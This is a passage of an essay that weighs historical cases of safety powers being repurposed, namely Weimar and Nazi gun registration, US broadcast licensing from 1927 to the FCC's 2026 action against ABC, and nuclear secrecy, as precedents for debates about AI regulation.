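People who say that safety rules prepare the way for fascism most often cite a precedent from the American debate about guns. In the usual version, Germany made its citizens register their firearms, Hitler used the lists to confiscate the guns, and the Holocaust followed because the victims could not fight back. *On Gun Registration, the NRA, Adolf Hitler, and Nazi Gun Laws* (Harcourt, 2004) reports that the National Rifle Association (NRA), America's best-known gun-rights group, has claimed since at least 1968 that every dictatorship over a free people began with a weapons register. Charlton Heston, the actor who became the NRA's president, said "First comes registration, then confiscation". The group's lobbying arm, the NRA-ILA, was still promoting the argument in *How the Nazis used gun control* (2013).

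Germany had weapons registers and the Nazis inherited them, but some of the evidence in circulation is bad. Harcourt found 115 references in news archives to a speech in which Hitler supposedly celebrated 1935 as the year of full gun registration. The quotation is probably a fraud, since nobody has found the original and the Nazis passed no registration law that year.

### The republic's weapons laws

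Germany's defeat in the First World War led to years of street fighting. In January 1919, during a communist revolt in Berlin, the new government ordered everyone to surrender all firearms or face up to five years in prison. In March, the defence minister announced that troops would shoot anyone who bore arms against them, and a further order extended this to anyone who possessed a weapon. Hundreds of Berliners died under these orders, according to *Nazi Firearms Law and the Disarming of the German Jews* (Halbrook, 2000). Stephen Halbrook, an American lawyer who litigates for gun rights, has done most of the archival work on this subject.

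The surrender order remained in force until 1928, although many people ignored it. The Law on Firearms and Ammunition, which parliament passed that April without a debate, replaced it with licensing. People needed one police permit to acquire a gun and another to carry it. The police could issue permits only to people of undoubted reliability, and the law excluded "gypsies" by name. Dealers kept books that the police could inspect, and sellers sent used permits to the police, so the police had a record of lawful purchases.

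The law required no permit for keeping a gun at home, unless the owner had more than five of the same type. Kuenzer, the official who explained the law in the press, admitted that requiring a permit for possession would have given the state the tightest control. But he thought it would also have encouraged people to denounce each other, and that the police could not have enforced it.

A broader register came three years later, as a measure against political violence. In 1931, the authorities discovered plans for a Nazi takeover that called for executing anyone who did not hand over their guns within 24 hours, according to *How the Nazis Used Gun Control*. Werner Best, later a senior Gestapo official, wrote the plans. A presidential emergency decree of December 8, 1931 then allowed the German states to require the registration of firearms, blades and similar weapons. Where a state did so,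 the police could also take the weapons into custody if "public security and order" required it.

In early 1932, the interior minister warned the states to keep the lists away from "radical elements" during local disturbances. He suggested storing them in central district offices instead of local police stations, according to ministry files cited in Halbrook's *Arms in the Hands of Jews Are a Danger to Public Safety* (2009). Halbrook also quotes an official in Königsberg who said privately that the decree had been about as effective as hitting water, because only decent and peaceable people had registered anything.

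### Searches after January 1933

Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933. Two weeks later Hermann Göring, who now controlled the Prussian interior ministry, told officials to draw up lists of people with firearm licences. According to a 2013 Washington Times review of a later book by Halbrook, Halbrook traced this process in Brandenburg and found that officials targeted Jews and political opponents.

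Police and storm troopers, the Nazi party's uniformed fighters, also searched homes and party offices across the country. Often they hardly needed a list. Searchers looking for a supposed arsenal at Albert Einstein's house near Berlin found a bread knife. Six storm troopers went to the apartment of the widow of Friedrich Ebert, the republic's first president, to look for a republican flag. When her son said there was none, they searched for weapons instead and took his revolver and an expired permit.

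In April 1933, the police chief of Breslau ordered Jews to hand in their carry permits and shooting licences because they could not "be regarded as trustworthy". Harcourt presents this order as a use of the 1938 weapons law, which did not yet exist. The 1928 law was enough to support the order, because it already made permits depend on the police's opinion of the applicant. San Francisco's supervisors had used the same kind of discretion against Chinese laundry owners. In December 1935 Best, by then at the Gestapo, told the police to consult it before giving any Jew a weapons permit, and made clear that he expected very few approvals.

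### The law of 1938 and the ban on Jewish ownership

Wilhelm Frick, the Nazi interior minister, started work on a new weapons law in 1933. According to a commentary on his first draft, the government could relax the rules for "the population faithful to the state" once no enemy of the state had weapons. Frick then waited more than four years, partly because colleagues doubted the time was right.

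The law of March 18, 1938 abolished the acquisition permit for rifles, shotguns and ammunition and kept it only for handguns. It lowered the minimum age for buying a gun from 20 to 18 and extended carry permits from one year to three. Holders of annual hunting permits no longer needed a separate permit to acquire a handgun, and the law exempted many Nazi party officials. It barred Jews from making or selling weapons but did not yet forbid them to own any. But the police could forbid anyone to have a weapon if they considered him hostile to the state or a danger to public security.

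That autumn the Berlin police ordered Jews to surrender their weapons. Halbrook found three arrest reports from early October in the city's archive. One concerns Alfred Flatow, a gymnast who had won gold for Germany at the 1896 Olympics. The police took a revolver, two pocket pistols, a dagger and 31 knuckledusters from him, and noted that he had registered the arms in January 1932. They then handed him over to the Gestapo. He starved to death in the Theresienstadt concentration camp in 1942. The police arrested Julius Gold on the same day as Flatow, for a pistol he had registered in February 1932. The third man, Alois Adler, had left his hunting gun with an acquaintance, and his report mentions no registration.

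On November 9, newspapers reported that the Berlin police had taken 1,702 firearms, 2,569 stabbing and cutting weapons and about 20,000 rounds of ammunition from the city's Jews. That night the Nazis began the pogrom known as the Night of Broken Glass. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the German police, announced that any Jew who possessed a weapon would go to a concentration camp for up to 20 years. On November 11, Frick issued a regulation that banned Jews from having firearms, ammunition, blades or clubs.

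### Halbrook and Harcourt

Halbrook argues that the registers allowed the Nazis to find armed Jews and political opponents, and that the republic's laws gave them much of the authority to disarm these people. He relies on police reports, ministry correspondence, diaries and newspapers of the time. They show that the police had the 1932 registrations and consulted them. It is less certain how the police first learned of the guns. The report on Flatow lists the police station as the scene of the crime, and Halbrook infers that Flatow was probably there to hand in his weapons. If so, the police may have looked up his registration only after he arrived. Halbrook thinks it more likely that they already knew, but this is not in the reports.

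A Library of Congress study for the 1968 debate on American gun control found no evidence that the Germans had used registration lists to collect firearms. However, it dealt mainly with the countries Germany occupied and did not rule out the possibility. The Berlin reports therefore add to the evidence, although two men in one city are too few to show how often the police used the lists.

Harcourt, a law professor, compared the 1928 and 1938 laws clause by clause. He concluded that the Nazis loosened the rules for most Germans while they disarmed the Jews and went on to murder them. He worked from published texts and translations rather than archives, and he relied on Halbrook's own findings for much of the history. One translation came from a Jewish gun-rights group and another from a white supremacist who wanted to defend Hitler's record on guns. Harcourt checked a disputed passage against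 the German and found that the gun-rights group had wrongly given the length of a carry permit under the 1928 law as three years instead of one. He ended by asking historians to take up the subject.

Harcourt's reply rebuts the claims that Hitler introduced gun registration or disarmed the whole population. It has less force against Halbrook's claim about the lists, because a government can relax a law for its supporters and still use old records against everyone else. Frick's 1933 commentary describes roughly this plan. Harcourt thought it absurd to call the overall policy either for or against gun control.

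### What the registers added

The police could also find weapons by searching homes, questioning people and listening to informers. From July 1938, the authorities required Jews to register as Jews, so the police knew whose homes to search even without a list of guns. They learned where Adler's gun was by asking him.

Still, a register could make a difference, because searches are unreliable. During the November pogrom, six men ransacked the home of a Berlin Jew and missed an old army revolver in a bedroom drawer. If the police have a record of a gun, though, the owner has to produce it or explain where it went, so an order to surrender weapons is much harder to ignore. The lists probably made the disarming of people like Flatow faster and more complete.

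The 1931 decree's power to take weapons into custody may matter less than Halbrook suggests. He points out that the Berlin police justified their 1938 campaign with the decree's phrase about public security and order. But that was a standard phrase in German police law, and the 1938 law gave the police a newer power to forbid weapons to anyone they distrusted.

It is much harder to argue that the registers brought about the dictatorship. Hitler took office by appointment, before his government had access to the lists. If the official in Königsberg was right, the groups most likely to fight in the streets were also the least likely to have registered their weapons. The Social Democrats had an armed wing, and its members in the town of Northeim had a plan to obtain and distribute weapons and crush the Nazis, but they waited for an order from Berlin that never came. The new government armed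 about 60,000 storm troopers and nationalist veterans as auxiliary police in Prussia alone.

The claim about the Holocaust is weaker still. Most of the Jews whom the Nazis murdered lived outside Germany, where the republic's registers did not apply. Within Germany, Jewish leaders rejected armed resistance as futile and likely to provoke reprisals. In *Gun Control in the Third Reich*, Halbrook (2014) answers sceptics who doubt that more guns would have changed anything by arguing that the Nazis evidently thought they would, since they suppressed private weapons so ruthlessly. This is some evidence that they feared armed victims, but Halbrook also says the searches were partly an excuse to enter homes and harass people, so their intensity is a poor measure of that fear. With more guns, a few more people might have resisted arrest, but it does not follow that they could have stopped the genocide.

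Registration has also existed without leading to confiscation. When Harcourt wrote, Hawaii and the District of Columbia registered firearms, and 21 American states kept records of sales. He teased the NRA that, by the logic of its own slogan, if guns don't kill people, then registers don't confiscate guns. A register can still make confiscation easier without causing it, but his point suggests looking for the cause in the government that uses the register.

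### The Reichstag Fire Decree

On the night of February 27, 1933, the German parliament building burned. The government blamed the Communists and said they were planning a campaign of terror. The next day President Hindenburg signed an emergency decree "for the Protection of the People and the State". It suspended personal liberty, free expression, freedom of the press, the rights of assembly and association, and the privacy of mail and telephone calls. It also permitted house searches without the usual limits and let the national government take over any state government that failed to restore order. The decree remained in force until the end of Nazi rule.

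This was also a safety measure, at least in name, and it helped the dictatorship far more than any list of guns did, because it removed the protections that could have made the lists hard to abuse. With personal liberty suspended, the police could hold opponents without trial, and newspapers that might have reported the detentions faced closure. In March, a parliament whose Communist members had fled or were in custody gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws on its own, even ones that departed from the constitution.

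Critics of safety powers can fairly point out that Hindenburg issued the 1933 decree under Article 48 of the republic's constitution, which let the president take emergency measures to restore public order. The registration decree of 1931 rested on the same article. The founders meant Article 48 to protect the republic, so its use in 1933 is a strong example of repurposing. But the article gave the president power over everyone's basic rights, whereas a register gives the police information about who owns what.

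The German case supports a narrower warning, that a later government can misuse a register. The interior minister saw in 1932 that the lists would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and his advice to move them to central offices might have kept them from a mob that stormed a police station. But he did not plan for the Nazis taking over the government, and within a year they controlled the central offices too. Flatow had given his details to a republic that wanted to keep the Nazis from seizing power, and the Nazi police still had those details on file in 1938.

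## Broadcasting licences in the United States

Germany's weapons lists caused harm under a dictatorship, but American broadcasting shows how officials can misuse a technical power even in a country where courts, elections and newspapers keep working. In 1927 Congress required radio stations to have licences so that they would not interfere with each other's signals. The law forbade censorship from the start, but officials of both parties later used the licences to pressure stations over what they broadcast.

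### The Radio Act of 1927

Two nearby stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. A 1912 law let the secretary of commerce assign frequencies, but in 1926 a court ruled that he could not punish a station for using a different one. Herbert Hoover, then the secretary, asked the industry to regulate itself, with little success. In the Supreme Court's decision in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), Justice Byron White called the situation before 1927 "chaos".

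The *United States Radio Act of 1927* created a Federal Radio Commission with five members, no more than three of them from one party. Most of its powers were technical, such as assigning frequencies, limiting transmitter power and setting hours of operation, and stations had to give way to ships in distress. But there were more applicants than frequencies, so the commission also had to choose among applicants. The Act required it to grant a licence if this served "public convenience, interest, or necessity", but did not define those words. Congress saw a danger to free speech, so Section 29 denied the commission any power of censorship and forbade rules that interfered with free speech on the radio.

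In 1928 the commission told 164 of the more than 600 stations to prove that they served the public interest. More than 60 closed, which relieved some of the crowding. But the commission also began to judge what stations broadcast. In 1930 it refused to renew the licence of John Brinkley, a Kansas broadcaster who prescribed medicines on air to people he had never examined. The next year it refused to renew the licence of KGEF in Los Angeles, where the Reverend Robert Shuler attacked Catholics, Jews and city officials. The courts upheld both refusals. In Shuler's case the judges reasoned that the refusal was not censorship under section 29, because nobody had blocked his broadcasts in advance.

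### Why renewal gives officials leverage

The 1927 Act made it fairly hard to revoke a licence. The commission had to state a cause and give 30 days' notice, and the station could demand a hearing. But a broadcasting licence lasted three years at most. Although the station also had a right to a hearing at renewal, the commission could refuse if it did not find that renewal would serve the public interest.

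An invented example shows why a station might give in long before that. Suppose a station is worth $100 million, nearly all of it because of the licence, and a controversial programme will earn $500,000 before the next renewal. If the owner thinks the programme adds one percentage point to the risk of losing the licence, its expected cost is about $1 million, so he drops it. An official can cause this with a remark in a speech. A court then has no order to review, and the owner can say, perhaps truthfully, that the programme was unpopular.

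Rivals added to the pressure, because they could apply for the same frequency whenever a licence came up for renewal. Congress ended these contests in 1996, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Act of 1934*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which replaced the radio commission in 1934, must now find a station unfit before it can consider a rival. Congress also allowed eight-year licence terms, which give officials far fewer chances to pressure stations. A review of AI models before release would instead require a developer to return to officials with every new model.

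### The campaign against right-wing radio

The FCC set out its fairness doctrine in 1949, requiring stations to cover important public issues and present opposing views on them. The doctrine partly relaxed an earlier rule. For most of the 1940s, the agency had barred station owners from promoting their own opinions on air.

By the early 1960s, conservative preachers were buying time on hundreds of small stations. Carl McIntire, the most successful of them, was on about 475. The historian Paul Matzko describes in *The Radio Right* (2020) how the Kennedy administration and its allies responded. In December 1961 the union leaders Walter and Victor Reuther sent Attorney General Robert Kennedy a memorandum that suggested using the FCC and the tax authorities against the radical right. In 1963 the FCC ruled that a station that had sold time to one side of a controversy might have to give the other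 side time for free. This hurt small stations in particular. If a station sold a preacher 15 minutes and then had to give away another 15, it earned half as much per minute of airtime.

Supporters of Kennedy's nuclear test ban treaty used the rule that year to demand airtime to reply, and the Democratic National Committee did the same in the 1964 election. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reconstructed the operation in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976). The party's campaign sent 1,035 letters to stations and won 1,678 hours of free airtime. Bill Ruder, who had served in Kennedy's Commerce Department, told Friendly that the strategy was to "challenge and harass" right-wing broadcasters until it became too expensive to continue. Wayne Phillips, who ran the operation for the party, thought discouraging these broadcasts had mattered more than the free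 airtime.

Many stations dropped such programmes, though it is hard to say how many did so because of the complaints. The authorities had also withdrawn a tax exemption from Billy James Hargis, one of the leading preachers, and Barry Goldwater's heavy defeat in 1964 may have discouraged some of the audience.

Only one of these stations, WXUR near Philadelphia, lost its licence. It belonged to McIntire's seminary, and local civic and religious groups opposed its renewal. An FCC hearing examiner recommended renewal, but the commission refused it in 1970. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 1972, though one of the two judges in the majority relied only on the finding that the station had misled the FCC about its plans. WXUR closed in 1973. McIntire then broadcast for a few hours from a former minesweeper off New Jersey, until a court stopped him because he was interfering with another station.

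### Red Lion and the case for licences

The leading case on the doctrine arose from the same campaign. On November 27, 1964, WGCB, a small Pennsylvania station, carried a 15-minute broadcast in which Hargis attacked Fred Cook, the author of a critical book on Goldwater. Hargis said a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials. Cook demanded free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to provide the time whether or not Cook would pay.

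The Supreme Court upheld the order without dissent in 1969. Justice White reasoned that a licence gives its holder the use of a scarce frequency that others must do without, so the government may require the holder to share it. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* quotes his best-known line, that the right of viewers and listeners "is paramount". The broadcasters warned that stations would avoid controversy to escape demands for free airtime. White called this danger "at best speculative" and said the FCC could act against stations that avoided controversy.

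The Court's opinion describes Cook as a private author who had heard of an attack on him. According to Friendly, the Democratic National Committee had arranged to buy 50,000 copies of his book, and Cook had worked with Phillips on an article about right-wing radio. Cook may still have deserved a chance to reply, since the attack was real. But the Court judged the doctrine's risk to speech without knowing that a political party had been using the doctrine to discourage speech.

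The argument from interference is stronger than the argument from scarcity, because somebody has to stop two stations from using the same frequency in the same place. But the economist Ronald Coase pointed out in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that nearly everything is scarce, including land, and that the government could define rights to frequencies and sell them. The government has auctioned frequencies to mobile phone companies since 1994 without judging what their customers say. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers, even though many cities had only one daily paper.

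Supporters of the public-interest test have a better example in WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi. Almost 45 percent of people in its area were Black, but the station favoured segregation and kept civil rights leaders off the air. In the 1950s it interrupted an interview with the civil rights lawyer Thurgood Marshall and showed a sign blaming cable trouble. The FCC renewed the station's licence anyway. Viewers and the United Church of Christ went to court, and an appeals court overturned the renewal in 1969. If licences had depended only on technical criteria, these viewers would have had little recourse. But they won through the same kind of judgement about content that had ended Shuler's broadcasts.

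### Nixon and the Washington Post

On September 15, 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating the Watergate break-in, President Richard Nixon said on a White House tape that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" because it owned a television station and would have to get the licence renewed. He asked when the renewal was due. In a speech that December, his telecommunications adviser, Clay Whitehead, proposed giving stations longer licence terms and more protection from rivals, but warned that they would have to answer at renewal for bias in the network news they carried.

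By early January 1973, three challengers had filed against the Post's television station in Jacksonville, Florida, and one against its station in Miami. Several had ties to Nixon. The Post's publisher, Katharine Graham, wrote in *Personal History* (1997) that no other Florida station up for renewal faced a challenge. She put the legal costs at well over $1 million in two and a half years. The company's shares fell by more than half within months, although the whole stock market was also falling.

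The Post kept both licences and continued to report on Watergate, and Nixon resigned in 1974. The tape leaves little doubt about what he wanted, but nobody has shown that the White House organized the challenges. The Jacksonville station had made enemies by uncovering a segregationist speech by one of Nixon's Supreme Court nominees. A television licence was also valuable enough to attract businessmen who had no interest in politics. The renewal system might therefore have given Nixon the result he wanted even if he did nothing.

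### Intent and incentives

Ruder's account and Nixon's tape show that some people in both parties wanted to use licensing against their critics. But neither group had created the licensing power. Congress had tried to rule out censorship in 1927, and much of what followed involved using licensing for purposes Congress had not intended. Some of the people involved probably also believed they were making radio fairer. WXUR lost its licence under Nixon after a process that had begun under a Democrat, so a case against a station could outlast the administration that first had a reason to welcome it.

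Filing a complaint cost only a stamp, while the station had to hire a lawyer or give away airtime. Political parties and business rivals could therefore put pressure on a station without an official ordering anything. The FCC's discretion gave influence to anyone who could plausibly ask the agency to use it, as well as to the officials who are the usual concern.

But officials do not always give in to these incentives. In January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to office, FCC staff under a Democratic chair dismissed four complaints about political coverage. A conservative group filed three of them, about ABC, CBS and NBC stations. Critics of Fox News filed the fourth, which asked the FCC not to renew a Fox station's licence. The staff wrote that the agency should not act as a "free-roving arbiter of truth in journalism".

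### How the fairness doctrine ended

The FCC itself abolished the doctrine. Mark Fowler, whom Ronald Reagan had appointed to run the agency, thought that broadcasters should have the same freedom as newspapers. In 1985 the FCC reported that the doctrine made stations avoid controversial subjects, the danger that White had called speculative. In 1987 Congress voted to write the doctrine into law, with support from conservatives such as Newt Gingrich, who considered the networks biased. Reagan vetoed the bill in June, and in August the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine.

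The Federal Communications Commission's repeal of the fairness doctrine in 1987 counts against the view that agencies never give up power. It also provides some evidence about the doctrine's effects. The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found in 1997 that news, talk and similar formats grew from about 7 percent of AM stations in 1987 to about 28 percent in 1995. Some of the growth probably had other causes, since music had moved to FM and satellites made national talk shows cheap to distribute. But if the doctrine had encouraged discussion of public affairs, such discussion should have declined after the repeal.

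The FCC kept some of its powers over content, including a policy against deliberate "news distortion" and the rule on equal opportunities for candidates. The public-interest test also remained in the law. So a later chairman could put pressure on a network without a new statute.

### Kimmel's suspension

Brendan Carr became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission in January 2025. ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which gives the network's side of a later lawsuit, says that one of his first acts was to revive the three complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations. He did not revive the one against Fox.

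On September 15, 2025, the ABC late-night host Jimmy Kimmel criticized how Trump and his supporters had reacted to the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Two days later Carr said on a podcast, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." He said the companies could take action on Kimmel, or the FCC would have more work to do. Nexstar and Sinclair, which own many of the local stations that carry ABC's programmes, said they would stop showing Kimmel. ABC suspended him the same day. Besides holding FCC licences, Nexstar was also seeking the agency's approval for a $6.2 billion takeover.

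The suspension lasted less than a week. Viewers called for a boycott of Disney, which owns ABC, and Republican senators such as Ted Cruz and Rand Paul criticized Carr. Kimmel's first show back drew about 6.3 million viewers, several times his usual audience, even though Nexstar and Sinclair were still refusing to carry it. Both companies resumed carrying the show a few days later. Anyone could also watch the monologue online, where no FCC licence is required. A preacher whom stations dropped in the 1960s had no comparable way to reach his listeners.

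Carr's threat may not have caused the suspension. The companies might have feared angry viewers and advertisers anyway, and ABC calls the suspension an editorial judgment. But the threat came only hours earlier, and Trump publicly congratulated the network.

### The early review of ABC's licences

The dispute then moved from a podcast remark to the licences themselves. On April 23, 2026, Kimmel joked that Melania Trump had the glow of "an expectant widow". Two days later, there was a shooting at a White House correspondents' dinner that the president attended. On April 27, the president and his wife both demanded Kimmel's removal. The next day, the FCC ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply for licence renewal within 30 days, although none of their licences would expire before December 2028.

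The FCC's *Order* (2026) is three paragraphs long and does not mention Kimmel. It calls early renewal "essential" to an investigation into possible unlawful discrimination in Disney's diversity programmes. It adds that a review would let the FCC check whether ABC had met its public-interest obligations "more broadly". Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026) reports that Carr denied any political motive and said Disney had been evasive about documents.

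A bipartisan group of former FCC officials rejected this explanation. In *Opposition of Former Chairs, Commissioners, Chiefs of Staff, General Counsels*, their lawyers, Goodman, Lopez and colleagues (2026), pointed out that the renewal form does not ask about employment. Apart from an order to another company the day before, the FCC had last demanded an early renewal in 1972, from a station it suspected of misleading the agency. The lawyers also noted that the FCC would have to prove its case to revoke the licences, and that its notice about the review avoided that procedure.

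ABC argued that it could not win the review. A rule dating from the 1927 Act forbids the FCC to grant a renewal more than 30 days before a licence expires, so for years the FCC could refuse or delay renewal but could not lawfully approve it. On July 16 ABC decided not to broadcast a speech by Trump live on its main network, and in the speech he called for ABC's licences to be revoked. Carr later said the review would take ABC's decision into account.

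In February the FCC had asked whether ABC's talk show The View broke the equal-opportunities rule by interviewing a Senate candidate. No candidate had appeared on the show since, and ABC said its producers had passed over several possible guests because of the pressure. ABC had a reason to emphasize such losses because it was suing over lost freedom. But the absence of candidates during an election year is easy to check, and the admission about the guests was embarrassing for ABC's journalism.

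ABC sued on August 18. The FCC replied that only an appeals court could review its orders, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. If that were correct, ABC might have had to wait for a final decision, which the FCC could delay. The agency also argued that an injunction would "only hobble" its discrimination inquiry, as quoted in MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*. Fowler, who had led the FCC under Reagan, filed a declaration supporting ABC's request.

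On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan halted the early review. She found that ABC would probably succeed in showing unlawful retaliation, and wrote that "this is not a close case". She held that the possible loss of the licences was enough "to chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness", as quoted in Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026). In *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court had considered whether a rule for all stations might discourage speech, but AliKhan had to decide whether officials had singled out one company for what it said, which is a much easier case for a court. If her preliminary finding stands, the order of April 2026 was a pretext for retaliation, although it relied on a genuine law.

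The ruling came almost seven months after the order, and it has limits. Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that AliKhan refused to forbid "any actions, formal or informal" that might put pressure on ABC, because the network had not specified what those future threats would be. A remark like the one Carr made on the podcast might therefore fall outside her ruling. Commander (2026) reports in *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* that Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the FCC, called the agency a "paper tiger" whose threats fail when someone challenges them. She may be right about a company with Disney's lawyers, but a small station that receives the same letter has to decide whether it can afford to challenge it in court.

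Two days after the ruling, Carr said the FCC would "continue" its legal action against ABC, according to DailyFoxNews' *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr Plans Continued Legal Action Against ABC* (2026). He may not need an early review for every station. The licence for ABC's station in Durham, North Carolina, expires on December 1, 2028, so its ordinary renewal will come up while Trump is still in office.

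## Nuclear secrecy and the predicted police state

When Congress licensed radio stations, it also forbade censorship, and officials had to find ways around the ban. For nuclear technology, Congress wrote secrecy into the law. In the 1970s, some critics of nuclear power predicted that guarding the technology would destroy civil liberties. Critics of AI safety rules now make a very similar prediction, and the 1970s prediction can be checked against five decades of events.

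### The Atomic Energy Acts

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the wartime bomb programme from the army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It also made the government the only lawful owner of plutonium, enriched uranium and the plants that produced them. A second act in 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under licence.

Both acts include a category of information called restricted data. The 1954 version covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material they need, and using that material to produce energy, unless the government has released it. An ordinary official secret begins when an official classifies a document, but restricted data is secret from the moment it exists. A student who works out a bomb design from library books therefore holds a government secret, and she breaks the law if she passes it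 on with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country. The press lawyer Goodale (1979) noted in *'Born Classified'* that under this theory the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

Officials also used nuclear secrecy to avoid embarrassment. In 1947, an AEC memorandum called for keeping documents about radiation experiments on people secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In 1954, the commission revoked the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy annulled that decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

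### United States v. The Progressive

In 1979 The Progressive, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy protected nobody and kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

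Judge Robert Warren stopped publication on March 9 and issued a longer-lasting order on March 26 that covered only the technical passages. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, accepted that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. But he thought the article could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on designs that do not work. He recalled that French physicists in the 1930s had missed a simple point about chain reactions and nobody had noticed for about a year.

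Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but people can overthrow a dictator or repeal a bad law. Wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this a "disparity of risk".

Many people reason about AI in the same way, and the argument has two weaknesses. First, even a tiny chance of annihilation can outweigh a certain loss of freedom, so a judge needs some test of how likely the disaster is. Warren did look for evidence, and relied partly on the physicist Hans Bethe, who swore that the public literature did not contain the design. Second, the argument assumes that people can always undo a loss of freedom, which Thiel and others deny when they warn of lock-in.

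The evidence for the design's secrecy soon weakened. On April 3, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory sent Bethe several documents he thought directly relevant to the case, including some about a Soviet physicist's disclosures in 1976. The government kept his covering letter classified until 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2002). In May, a researcher for the defence found a secret report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. In a talk that June, which Minnesota Public Radio (1979) recorded, Knoll said the order barred him even from saying whether another newspaper's article on the subject was accurate. Warren refused to lift the order and wrote a second opinion that the defendants were not allowed to read, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

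In September the Madison Press Connection printed a letter about the bomb, with a diagram, by Charles Hansen, an amateur. The newspaper had a circulation of 11,398, according to Time's *Printing atomic "secrets"*. The Justice Department dropped its case against The Progressive the next day. It also dropped its case against Berkeley's student newspaper, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. The department said publication had made the dispute pointless, though it may also have feared losing on appeal. The appeals court lifted Warren's order on September 28, and The Progressive printed the article unchanged. In *The H-bomb Secret*, the editors admitted the article contained technical errors and said the attempt to suppress it had led to the disclosure of far more information than it contained.

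The government kept a magazine from publishing an article for more than six months, but the effort failed once enough other people had the information. No higher court ruled on whether information can be "born secret," and the definition is still in the statute.

### What Ayres and Jungk predicted

Reactors produce plutonium as a by-product. In the early 1970s, American companies left it mixed with highly radioactive waste, which made it very hard to steal. The Atomic Energy Commission was considering a plan to separate the plutonium and use it as reactor fuel, which would mean trucks carrying material usable in bombs between commercial plants. In *Policing Plutonium*, Ayres (1975) asked what the government would have to do to keep the plutonium safe.

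Plants already kept accounts of their plutonium, but the rules allowed 0.5 percent to go missing. A plant that handled 2,000 kilograms a year could lose 10 kilograms without exceeding the limit, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms. Ayres therefore expected the government to investigate the workers. In 1974, Congress had authorized the Atomic Energy Commission to check workers' "character, associations, and loyalty". One plant in Oklahoma was already giving workers lie detector tests that asked whether they belonged to the union, had talked to reporters or had taken part in anti-nuclear activities.

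Ayres expected the police to infiltrate political groups and tap telephones to stop thieves from outside. He doubted that judges would object, because they had rejected none of the 816 wiretap applications in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972. If someone did steal plutonium, the authorities would have trouble detecting it from a distance and would have to search whole neighbourhoods house by house, perhaps under martial law. He expected courts to allow all this because a wrong decision could lead to the destruction of a city. Warren's ruling four years later fits that prediction well. Ayres thought an authoritarian "nuclear priesthood" might eventually replace ordinary law enforcement.

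The Austrian writer Robert Jungk coined the term "atomic state" in February 1977 at a rally against a nuclear plant in Brokdorf, West Germany, and used it as the title of a book that year. The American edition was called *The New Tyranny: How Nuclear Power Enslaves Us*. Jungk argued that people would have to guard radioactive waste for the thousands of years it stays dangerous, and that once there were enough plants, the guarding would permanently change politics. He expected states to combine all their data on citizens into "a single warning and control system", as quoted in Robert Jungk Bibliothek's *Robert Jungk's Stand Against Nuclear Energy*.

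In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued more generally that some technologies seem to require a certain kind of authority, while others merely suit it. His clearest example of the first kind was the atom bomb, which needs a strict chain of command in any country. But he distinguished between how people run a technology and how they run the society around it. A ship in a democracy may still need a captain whom everyone obeys. Winner worried that the discipline inside plutonium plants would spread to everyone else.

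Ayres thought the loss of liberty was a reason to keep plutonium out of commerce, and Jungk thought it was a reason to give up nuclear power. Unlike today's critics of AI regulation, neither wanted the controls loosened. By Ayres and Jungk's reasoning, someone who believes that only a police state could make AI safe should oppose building it. A critic who wants the technology without the controls also has to show that the danger is small.

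### What happened

Much of what they described did happen on a limited scale. In 1976 Britain's Parliament gave the nuclear industry's own police force wider powers to carry guns. Diamond (1981), a newspaper reporter's survey of American practice, describes background checks, surveillance and guards authorized to use deadly force. Fifth Estate's *Nukes and Civil Liberties* reports that Texas police admitted keeping a file on Robert Pomeroy, a pilot who led the opposition to a nuclear plant. West German intelligence illegally bugged Klaus Traube, a nuclear industry manager, because it suspected him of passing secrets to terrorist sympathizers. In July 1977 a French police grenade killed a demonstrator at the site of the Superphénix reactor. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior to prevent a protest against weapons tests, killing a photographer.

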